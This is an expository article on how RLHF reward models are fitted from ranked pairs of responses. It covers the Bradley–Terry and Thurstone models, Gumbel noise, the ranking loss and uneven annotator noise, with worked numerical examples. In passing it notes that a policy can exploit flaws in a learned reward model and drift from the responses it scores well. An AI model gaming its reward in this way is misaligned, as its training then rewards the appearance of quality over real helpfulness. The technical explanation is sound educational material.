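# Why reward models can be learned from ranked pairs when the true reward cannot be observed

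## The reward that cannot be observed, and the comparisons that can

A reward model is a trained function that takes an AI system's response and returns a number meant to estimate how good people would find it. To train a chatbot, developers have it produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and use an optimiser to make the high-scoring ones more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits it with the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It is statistically unusual because nobody measures the quantity that the reward model predicts. People instead judge which of two answers is better, and the model has to learn its scores from those judgments.

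The input to a language model is the *prompt*, written x, and its output is the *response*, y. One prompt can yield many different responses because the model draws its words at random from a probability distribution. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability π(y|x). The term comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A policy takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that starts out switching the heater on and off at random and learns over many attempts to switch it on when the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. A thermometer supplies everything the thermostat's reward depends on. In RLHF, the action is a complete response and the reward r(x, y) is a single number for the whole response, but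 no instrument measures what that reward depends on.

Lambert gives two answers to the question of how to sleep better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine in the evening and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a short plan under headings, with steps for tonight, daily habits, a one-line rule about wake time and caffeine, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Both are sound advice. Most readers could say which answer they would prefer, but they would have to make up a number if asked how many points better it was.

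### Three stages of training

Classic RLHF starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. After its initial training on web text, a language model continues a text rather than answering a question. In Lambert's transcript, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and an international convention on plant varieties. Developers fix this by training the model further on prompts paired with good responses, until it reliably answers.

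In the next stage, *reward modelling*, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt and an *annotator*, who may be a person or another AI system, picks the better one. Each pick is recorded as a *comparison*, which consists of the prompt, the winner and the loser. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. It is trained with a ranking loss, an objective that favours scoring winners above losers.

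In the last stage, *optimisation*, the policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to do well on the following objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about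 0.23 points of reward, so the change helps only if the response's reward is high enough to offset the penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), best known for a method that needs no separate reward model, gives two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from its starting model. The penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of responses that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason reflects a limitation of reward models, which are trustworthy near the responses that annotators compared. Without the penalty, a policy trained to raise its score will drift away from those responses.

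### A regression without its target

Developers cannot fit a reward model by ordinary regression because they have no recorded true rewards to fit it to. An estate agent who wants to predict house prices can collect past sales, each with a description of the house and its sale price, and choose the function whose predictions are closest to the recorded prices. To fit a reward model r the same way, developers would minimise the sum of (r(x, y) − r*(x, y))² over many prompts x and responses y, where r*(x, y) is the *true reward*, the score that people's judgement really attaches to the response. They have the prompts, the responses and a network flexible enough to serve as r, but r* exists only in people's heads, if it exists at all, and no instrument can measure it.

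Rafailov and colleagues state the standard assumption that preferences come from "some latent reward model r*(y, x), which we do not have access to". In statistics, a latent quantity is one that is inferred from its effects and never observed directly. The method has to assume that r*, which an economist would recognise as a utility function, exists and that it gives each response a single number that lies behind everybody's choices.

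Lambert considers it effectively impossible to write a reward formula that captures human preferences about text. Lambert's practical reason for collecting comparisons instead is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For example, an annotator who could not write a decent sleep plan can still recognise one.

Comparisons are weaker evidence than prices, though. As Lambert stresses, the winner of a comparison is better than the alternative shown but need not be correct, since both responses may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts comparisons with the labels in a mathematics dataset, which are true or false whoever reads them. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and their cultural backgrounds influence their choices. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and one may prefer a wrong answer because it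 sounds confident. A single comparison therefore reflects other influences as well as the true reward. *Choice noise* is whatever makes the choice between the same two responses vary from one annotator or occasion to the next.

### Log-odds and the logistic function

Because of choice noise, it is natural to describe a pair of responses by the proportion of annotators who prefer one to the other. If a very large number of annotators compared the two sleep answers and 73% preferred the plan, the plan's *win probability*, p, would be 0.73. Proportions are hard to compare directly with rewards because a proportion must stay between 0 and 1, while the *reward gap*, the difference between two scores, can be any number, positive or negative.

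Two steps remove the mismatch. The *odds* are p/(1 − p), the number of wins per loss, which for p = 0.73 comes to about 2.7. Odds run from zero upwards without limit. Their natural logarithm, log(p/(1 − p)), is the *log-odds*, and it covers the whole number line: zero for an even split, positive for a favourite, negative for an underdog. The plan's log-odds are almost exactly 1. The *logistic function* makes the return journey, from log-odds to probability:

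σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

| Log-odds z | Win probability σ(z) | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |

Each one-unit step multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, wherever it falls on the scale. The increase in probability shrinks, from 23 percentage points between zero and one to 15 between one and two and 7 between two and three.

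Nearly all reward modelling from pairs uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their rewards. If the two sleep answers have a reward gap of 0, annotators split evenly; with a gap of 1, 73% favour the better answer, and with a gap of 2, 88% do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it gives a simple training objective. The assumption needs a stronger justification than this for the fitted numbers to be meaningful.

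### From comparative judgement to chatbots

Scoring things by comparing them is much older than language models. In "A Law of Comparative Judgment", published in 1927, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed that the impression a thing makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. He proposed that how often one thing beats another shows how far apart the two typically lie. Thurstone applied the approach to matters with no physical scale, such as how serious people think different crimes are. Developers of reward models also have to score something that has no physical scale.

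In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version now in use. It gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score, which makes the chance of winning the logistic function of the item's score minus the other's.

Economists had meanwhile reached single-number scales by a different argument. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points to the 1947 theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. This result is RLHF's justification for fitting a single score, but Lambert objects that annotators' preferences hardly satisfy the axioms.

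Paul Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning in 2017 with "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Outcome School's tutorial *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?* explains that a person watched two short clips of a machine's behaviour and picked the better one, and a reward model fitted to those picks replaced a hand-written reward. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the full three-stage procedure to general instructions to produce InstructGPT, the immediate predecessor of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the first stage used roughly 10,000 examples, the reward model 33,000 prompts and the optimisation 31,000. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt, so there were far more comparisons than prompts.

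### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers now prefer to train models with a program that checks answers, rather than a learned reward model, wherever the task allows it, as with arithmetic or software that has tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time with almost no computation, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. The guide recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

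Written rubrics handle some of the cases in between. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as a way to break the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a single reward, which therefore depends heavily on the model that does the assessing. In November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* called training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. Its own runs used no KL penalty, and one of them raised the model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%.

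Comparisons are left with the tasks that are hard to check, and developers handle these tasks differently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. For hard-to-check tasks it uses rubrics and a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it, and it says that a small set of human annotations is now enough. NVIDIA also uses a generative reward model, but trains it on human preference data, including votes from a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used this model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, which covered 21 task environments, and again in a separate RLHF stage near the end. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a mixture of rules, trained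 scoring models and generative ones. It explains that the trained scorers are efficient and steady but easier to exploit, while the generative ones resist exploitation but fluctuate more.

Rubrics can also be learned from ranked pairs. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write the criteria and another to apply them, and the reinforcement learning that improves both uses only records of which response was preferred. The plain Bradley–Terry reward model is no longer central in some laboratories, but comparisons remain a source of information about what people want.

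A comparison gives an order but no distance, yet a reward model trained on comparisons returns scores with definite distances between them. Where do those distances come from? Many different reward functions would produce exactly the same choices, so which features of r* stay undetermined, and does a policy trained on the wrong function perform worse? The argument also assumes that a single score underlies everyone's choices and that the noise has a particular shape. Real annotators may violate both assumptions, and what does the fitted number mean when they do? Finally, how could anyone tell that the learned reward was wrong without the true reward to compare it with?

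## How inconsistent choices reveal the distance between two scores

We can estimate the distance between two rewards because annotators disagree. If every annotator who compared the two sleep answers picked the plan, its win probability would be 1, and we could tell that its true reward was higher but not by how much. If annotators were always this consistent, true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would lead to the same choices as true rewards of 100, 1 and 0. Real annotators disagree, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes, in setting up its model, that they are least consistent when the reward gap is small. How often the worse response wins therefore indicates how close the two rewards are.

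When an experimenter makes one of two weights heavier in tiny steps, the share of judgments that call it heavier rises smoothly. Psychologists in the 1920s still spoke of a "just noticeable difference", a step below which nobody could tell two weights apart, but Thurstone objected in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that nobody had ever found one. The "just noticeable" difference is only the point at which the share passes an agreed level, such as 75%. Measurement depends on the smooth rise, because each win probability then corresponds to one distance. The size of that distance depends on how the noise in the judgments behaves.

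### From noise to the logistic curve

Take two responses to one prompt, A and B, with true rewards r*_A and r*_B. An annotator who reads A does not register r*_A exactly. Choice noise pushes the impression up or down, so the annotator has a *perceived value*

u_A = r*_A + ε_A

where ε_A is a random error. B has a perceived value of its own, u_B = r*_B + ε_B, and the annotator picks whichever is higher. Economists call this a random utility model. A wins when u_A is greater than u_B, which is the same as saying that ε_B − ε_A is less than r*_A − r*_B. The win probability is the chance that the difference between the two errors stays below the reward gap. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

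Deriving a formula requires choosing a distribution for the errors. The Bradley–Terry model follows if each error is an independent draw from a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. For a Gumbel error, the chance of a value no greater than t is exp(−e^(−t)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give the short derivation in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

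Adding r*_A to a Gumbel error shifts its distribution by r*_A, so the chance that A's perceived value is at most t is exp(−a·e^(−t)), where a = e^(r*_A). For B it is exp(−b·e^(−t)), where b = e^(r*_B).

Now suppose A's perceived value comes out at exactly t. The probability density of that event is the slope of A's curve at t, which is a·e^(−t)·exp(−a·e^(−t)). A then wins if B's perceived value is below t, which has probability exp(−b·e^(−t)). Multiplying the two gives

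a·e^(−t) · exp(−(a + b)·e^(−t))

A's win probability is the total of this product over every possible t. Apart from a constant, the product is itself a Gumbel density, the one with a + b where A's curve had a. The constant is a/(a + b), and any density totals 1, so

P(A beats B) = a/(a + b) = e^(r*_A) / (e^(r*_A) + e^(r*_B)) = σ(r*_A − r*_B)

Bradley and Terry published this formula, with a and b as the two strengths. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves the same theorem for the scores of a trained reward model. If we draw a Gumbel variable centred on each score, the winner's draw is higher with probability σ(reward gap).

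Hamilton and colleagues retell a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why people's errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. An impression combines many small signals. If the mind averages them, the error tends towards a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. If the strongest signal decides the impression, the error tends, for many kinds of signal, towards a Gumbel distribution. A reader who judges the sleep plan by its most striking piece of advice would be close to the second case. The argument makes Gumbel noise plausible, but it relies on an assumption about how people read, not on measurements.

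Ranked pairs cannot confirm that the errors are Gumbel. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that the Bradley–Terry model requires only the difference between the two errors to be logistic, and that other error distributions also meet this requirement. Gumbel errors become the only candidates once people also choose among three options at a time. Yellott also argued for them with a thought experiment about drinks. Someone offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should choose coffee just as often when there are ten identical servings of each. Among models in which people choose the option with the highest perceived value, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this.

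Thurstone had used normal errors, and the difference between two normal errors is also normal. The win probability is therefore Φ(gap/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference. In the simplest version in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, all the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. The distance between two things is then 1.4142·z, where z is the value at which Φ equals the observed win probability. The multiplier is the square root of 2 because the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of either error.

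Independence is a simplification, and Thurstone described two ways it can fail. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, but this raises both perceived values equally, so it cancels out of the choice. Contrast instead makes a specimen look worse beside a fine one, which exaggerates the distance between them. Thurstone expected both effects to be small for complex things such as handwriting. By analogy, they may also be small for essays and chatbot answers, which are at least as complex.

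### What the model assumes about annotators

The developers who brought the Bradley–Terry model into RLHF did not spell out what it implies about the people making the comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, do so with three assumptions:

1. Every response to a prompt has a true reward, and this is a fixed number.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The same annotator facing the same pair always makes the same choice.
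3. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, for every prompt and every pair of responses.

In this version, all the randomness comes from who happens to do the judging. Thurstone instead began with a single observer who compares the same two weights hundreds of times and does not always give the same answer. He treated the move from one observer to a crowd as an additional assumption, safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". The algebra is the same in both versions, so the 27% who preferred the one-sentence sleep answer could be people who would choose the plan on another day, or a settled minority who like short answers. An ordinary set of comparisons does not distinguish the two, though asking everyone twice would.

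In the second assumption, "bias" covers only what varies between annotators. If all annotators favor headings and bullet points to the same degree, that preference behaves like part of the true reward, and the fitted score will include it.

The third assumption can hold even when a response takes part in more than one comparison. If the biases of responses A, B and C are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread, the difference between any two of them is logistic. Sun and colleagues raise the objection that the bias difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, yet the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. They answer that these two differences are not independent, because B's bias appears in both.

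### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a very large number of annotators compare three responses to one prompt, pair by pair.

| Pair | Win probability | Log-odds | Normal z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.616 |
| B over C | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.616 |
| A over C | 88.1% | 2.00 | 1.180 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gaps, so A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set C to 0, which puts B at 1 and A at 2.

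We could have found scores to fit the first two rows whatever their percentages were, so only the third row tests the model. The gap from A to C must equal the sum of the two shorter gaps, so the model predicts log-odds of 2, or an 88.1% chance that A wins. The annotators chose A at that rate. If A had beaten C only 75% of the time, no three scores could have reproduced the table.

A wins 2.72 times for each loss to B, and B wins 2.72 times for each loss to C. Multiplying these odds gives A's odds against C, which are 7.39. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with proving in 1955 that this multiplication rule is enough to produce the Bradley–Terry formula, without any assumptions about perceived values or noise. Someone who rejects the assumption of Gumbel noise can still accept the model as the claim that odds multiply along a chain, and can check that claim against data.

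Thurstone's version makes a slightly different prediction. It adds the z values, so 0.616 plus 0.616 gives 1.232, which corresponds to a win probability of 89.1%. The two models agree on the first two pairs by construction and differ by one percentage point on the third. To detect a difference that small, annotators would have to compare A with C about 4,000 times, which nobody does for one pair of chatbot answers. The standard error of a proportion near 88% is √(0.88 × 0.12/n), and it falls to half a percentage point only when n reaches roughly 4,000. Even this calculation assumes that the two 73.1% figures are exact.

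Yellott reports that in 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a table showing that the two models' predictions for pairs are virtually identical. Hamilton and colleagues also say that the fitted models are usually very similar. They differ at the extremes, where the logistic model gives very surprising choices a higher probability. If A beats B 95.3% of the time and B beats C equally often, a gap of 3 for each pair in the logistic model, then C should beat A about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 2,400 under the normal model.

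A survey of 303 students in Vienna shows how the check works on real choices. For each pair of six universities, the students said where they would prefer to spend a semester abroad. Among those with a preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59 (counts reprinted in Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). The log-odds are 0.71 and 0.72, which add up to 1.43, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that London will beat Milan 80.7% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 81.3%. London won by 221 to 56, or 79.8%, and both predictions differ from this by less than the sampling error of two or three points.

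Other triples in the survey fit less well. St. Gallen beat Milan 140 to 135, and Barcelona beat Milan 132 to 104. From these counts, Barcelona should get about 55% of the choices against St. Gallen, but St. Gallen won 144 to 134. The discrepancy in log-odds is 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.21, so chance could easily have produced it. The standard error treats the three counts as independent, though the same students supplied all of them.

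The distance between two scores can be estimated more precisely when the responses are closely matched. Thurstone warned that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the estimated distance in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.2 for the 55% pair and about 1.0 for the 99% pair. One more win for the weaker response changes a 99% result to 98% and cuts the estimated distance from 4.6 to 3.9. If the weaker response never wins, the estimate is infinite, and Cattelan describes the same difficulty with tournament players who win every match. A long distance is easier to measure through a series of intermediate responses, spaced closely enough that the weaker one in each neighboring pair still wins fairly often.

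The logistic and normal curves give nearly the same results, but some other kinds of noise do not. Thurstone reported that assuming errors are spread evenly over a fixed range leads to gross discrepancies with experimental data. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong curve between reward gap and win probability can distort the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them, and develops methods that learn a policy without choosing a curve in advance. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, estimate scores without specifying the noise distribution and apply their method to basketball results. The method also requires measuring another influence on each contest, one that varies continuously over a wide enough range. The distances between scores therefore depend on both the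 choices and an assumption about noise, although choosing between the logistic and normal curves makes little difference.

### The size of the noise is the unit of the score

The example gave A a score of 2, but 2 of what? To answer that, it helps to write the size of the noise explicitly, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) does with a scale τ. Multiplying every error by τ changes the win probability to

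P(A beats B) = σ((r*_A − r*_B)/τ)

With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, A beats B with probability σ(1), or 73.1%. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 and τ to 2 gives σ(2/2), the same probability, and the probabilities for the other two pairs don't change either. Song and colleagues give the general argument. A wins when its reward gap exceeds the difference in noise, and multiplying both sides of that inequality by the same positive number does not change whether it holds. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish large rewards with heavy noise from proportionally smaller rewards with less noise, however many are collected.

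The standard model sets τ to 1, which makes the noise the unit of measurement. A Gumbel error with τ = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so one point of reward is roughly 0.8 standard deviations of the error in judging a single response. Thurstone proposed the same kind of unit for psychology in general, the standard deviation of the impressions that one chosen stimulus makes. The same choices correspond to different gaps under different conventions. A win probability of 73.1% is a gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, 0.87 on Thurstone's, and 0.616 for Sun and colleagues, who give the *difference* between two normal errors a standard deviation of 1.

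Scores can therefore change even when the responses do not. Suppose a developer rewrites the annotators' instructions and halves the noise in their choices. A now beats B 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%, and a reward model fitted to the new comparisons will give scores of 4, 2 and 0 to responses that previously scored 2, 1 and 0. This change affects the policy, because training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, and doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty's coefficient β. A developer who knows that the noise has changed uniformly can undo the effect by doubling β. When two reward models are compared, a wider spread of scores does not necessarily mean larger differences in quality.

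### When the noise is uneven

Distances between scores can be measured in a single unit only if judges' errors are equally large for every item. Thurstone doubted from the start that they are, and *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows what happens when they differ, using handwriting specimens as an example. Judges agree closely about specimen A, but their errors are 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B's score is one standard deviation of A's errors above A's score, and C's is one standard deviation of B's errors above B's. The judges then prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often. A model that assumes equal noise therefore assigns the same value to both distances, although the second is 1.5 times the first.

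In another of Thurstone's examples, B and C are equally good, but only C is hard to judge. Against a weaker specimen A, B might win 90 to 95% of the time and C only 70 to 80%, because some judges see little in C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 92% and 75% would imply that B scores 1.34 higher than C and should beat it 79% of the time, but they actually split evenly. A chatbot answer that opens with a joke could easily be hard to judge in the same way. The consistency check from the three-response example would reveal the error if annotators compared B with C directly.

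Thurstone compared the number of unknowns with the number of pairs to see how many responses are needed. With three responses and equal noise, there are two unknown distances and three pairs, which leaves one pair as a check. If the amount of noise can differ between responses, there are four unknowns, and three pairs are too few. Four responses give six pairs for six unknowns, which is enough to solve for them but not to test the answer. Five responses give ten pairs for eight unknowns, which leaves two as a check. Allowing unequal noise makes the model more realistic but leaves much less evidence to test it.

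Differences in how carefully annotators choose cause another distortion. Suppose all annotators share the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, but half are careful, with τ = 0.5, and half careless, with τ = 2. The careful half prefer A to B 88.1% of the time and the careless half 62.2%, so the pooled figure is 75.2%, with log-odds of 1.11. B against C gives the same result. The pooled model therefore predicts log-odds of 2.21 between A and C, a win probability of 90.2%, but the actual figure is 85.7%, the average of 98.2% and 73.1%. The mixture violates the Bradley–Terry model even though each half satisfies it perfectly and both share the same rewards. About 240 comparisons of A with C would be enough to reveal this discrepancy, far fewer than the 4,000 needed to tell Gumbel noise from normal. For anyone checking a set of comparisons, whether the noise is equal across annotators deserves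 more attention than its exact shape.

*PEBS* (2026) traces the problem to the usual objective for fitting reward models, which ignores who made each judgment and so mixes up differences between raters with differences in reward. It instead estimates an adjustment for each rater, pulled towards the group average when that rater has supplied little data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the size of the noise depend on what the developer knows about the annotator. The developer then has to estimate reward and noise together, which is harder, and still has to choose a fixed quantity, such as one annotator's noise, as the unit.

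Noise that differs between prompts is harder to detect. Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses whose true scores differ by 1. On a clear factual question, τ is 1 and the better response wins 73% of the time. On an ambiguous request, τ is 2 and the better response wins 62% of the time, so the fitted gap is only 0.5. Every gap on the ambiguous prompt shrinks by the same factor, so the gaps still add up and the consistency check passes. The fitted scores also rank the responses correctly on both prompts, but the same fitted gap now represents a larger true improvement on the ambiguous one. A policy trained with one value of β will therefore move half as far towards the better response on the ambiguous prompt, even though the true improvement is the same. Some developers may want that caution where people disagree, but it is built into the fitted scores whether they want it or not.

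*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise does vary in this way, and that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. It estimates that 39% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgments, are noisy, and that noise in other collections ranges from minor discrepancies to almost 50%. The paper treats noisy comparisons as corrupted labels that teach a reward model the wrong patterns. The random utility model suggests that disagreement at this rate need not be corruption. If two responses have a reward gap of 0.45, people will prefer the lower-reward response 39% of the time even when they judge carefully, and that rate makes it possible to estimate the gap. If a developer removed all of these choices, the remaining verdicts would be unanimous and would not show how far apart the two rewards are.

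Alternatively, the reward model can estimate the spread as well as the score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each response a distribution of ratings on a scale. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape. A response that divides opinion can have a wide distribution, or one with two peaks. The paper reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4% better than earlier reward models on standard tests. It compares complete systems built on different language models, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from relaxing the assumption of equal noise.

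## How the ranking loss fits a reward model

The scores so far were calculated from win probabilities, which take many annotators per pair to measure. Developers rarely have these probabilities when they train a reward model. They have a long list of comparisons, in which most pairs are judged only once, and an optimiser that adjusts a network to lower a loss. The ranking loss turns each verdict into a small correction to the network. Where verdicts conflict, the corrections cancel out once the reward gap equals the log-odds of winning.

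### One comparison through the network

One annotator, for example, preferred the sleep plan to the one-sentence answer. The developer joins the prompt to each response and runs the two texts separately through the same network, with the same parameters. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the network converts each text into a long list of numbers, read off at the last word or word fragment, and the extra layer on top reduces that list to a score.

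Suppose the half-trained network gives the plan 0.2 and the one-sentence answer 0.5. The winner's score minus the loser's is −0.3, and σ(−0.3) is 0.43, so the model gave the verdict that actually occurred a probability of 43%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.85:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability of the verdict | Loss | Slope of the loss |
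|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The true reward r* appears nowhere in the formula. The annotator's only contribution is to settle which response goes in the winner's place, and Rafailov and colleagues accordingly treat the task as binary classification. (Direct preference optimization, their own method, keeps this loss but computes the scores from the policy's probabilities.)

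The logarithm comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. If the verdicts are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum with one term per comparison. Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the verdicts is a different problem from maximising their average log-probability. In the sleep example, if the plan wins 73.1% of the time and the model predicts a gap of d, the average probability it gives to the verdicts is 0.269 + 0.462·σ(d). This rises as d grows, so the best gap would be infinite. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. At a gap of 5, each win for the one-sentence answer adds a loss of 5.01, which keeps the best gap finite.

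### Where the gap settles

Let d be the plan's score minus the one-sentence answer's, whichever of them won. An optimiser moves d downhill on the loss, so everything depends on the slope. The slope of σ(d) itself is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). When the plan wins, the loss is −log σ(d), and its slope is

−σ(d)(1 − σ(d))/σ(d) = σ(d) − 1

When the one-sentence answer wins, the loss is −log(1 − σ(d)), and the same calculation gives a slope of σ(d). The plan wins 73.1% of the time, so the expected slope is

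0.731·(σ(d) − 1) + 0.269·σ(d) = σ(d) − 0.731

At d = 0 the slope is −0.231, so the optimiser widens the gap. The slope is −0.109 at d = 0.5 and zero at d = 1. At d = 2 it is +0.150, so the optimiser narrows the gap. Because σ(d) always increases with d, the slope is zero only at d = 1, which is the true reward gap if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

The ranking loss never has a slope of zero on a single verdict. At a gap of 1, each verdict for the plan pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.269, and each verdict against it pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.731. The plan wins 2.72 times as often as it loses, so the pushes cancel.

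The loss also stays above zero when the score gap is correct. At the correct gap of 1, the average loss on this pair is 0.582, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives both answers the same score. If the loss levels off well above zero, the reward model may still be perfect, with the remaining loss due to disagreement among annotators.

In a network, the optimiser changes the gap only indirectly, by changing parameters. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for one pair as (σ(d) − 1) times the gradient of the score difference, where d is now the winner's score minus the loser's. The first factor measures how wrong the prediction was. The second depends largely on how differently the network represents the two responses. The network represents two programs that differ by one fatal bug almost identically, so the gradients of their scores nearly cancel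 and the update is small even if the model ranked them the wrong way round. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, Xie and colleagues found that updates still grew with the distance between representations. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradient.

Their remedy divides each pair's loss by that distance, and it raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than 5% in some of their runs. A pair has the same weight whichever response won, so its expected gradient is still zero at the true gap. The division changes only how fast training reaches that gap and which pairs the model has learned by the time training stops.

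### Logistic regression on differences

The procedure is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It sets the log-odds of "yes" equal to a weighted sum of measured features plus a constant, the intercept. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on the French chatbot comparison site Compar:IA, fits the Bradley–Terry model this way. Each vote is a row and each chatbot has a column, which holds +1 if the chatbot was the first of the pair, −1 if it was the second and 0 otherwise. The fitted weights are the chatbots' scores. Adding columns for differences in presentation, such as length, makes it possible to estimate how strongly each one is associated with winning.

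A column for every response would be useless for a reward model, which has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues trace the solution to Springall, who in 1973 made each score a weighted sum of the item's features. The model then becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. A reward model's last layer also computes a weighted sum, using features that the rest of the network has learned. If the layer computes w·h + b from a response's features h, the gap between the two scores is w·(h_winner − h_loser), because b cancels.

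The regression has no intercept because an intercept would give one position an advantage, so two identical responses would no longer split the votes evenly. Such an advantage is sometimes realistic. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the examples of a sports team playing at home and a food that tasters prefer because they tried it first. A developer who recorded the order in which annotators saw the responses could estimate such an effect. But the ranking loss always puts the winner first, so an intercept added there could grow without limit and predict every verdict correctly even if all the responses had the same score.

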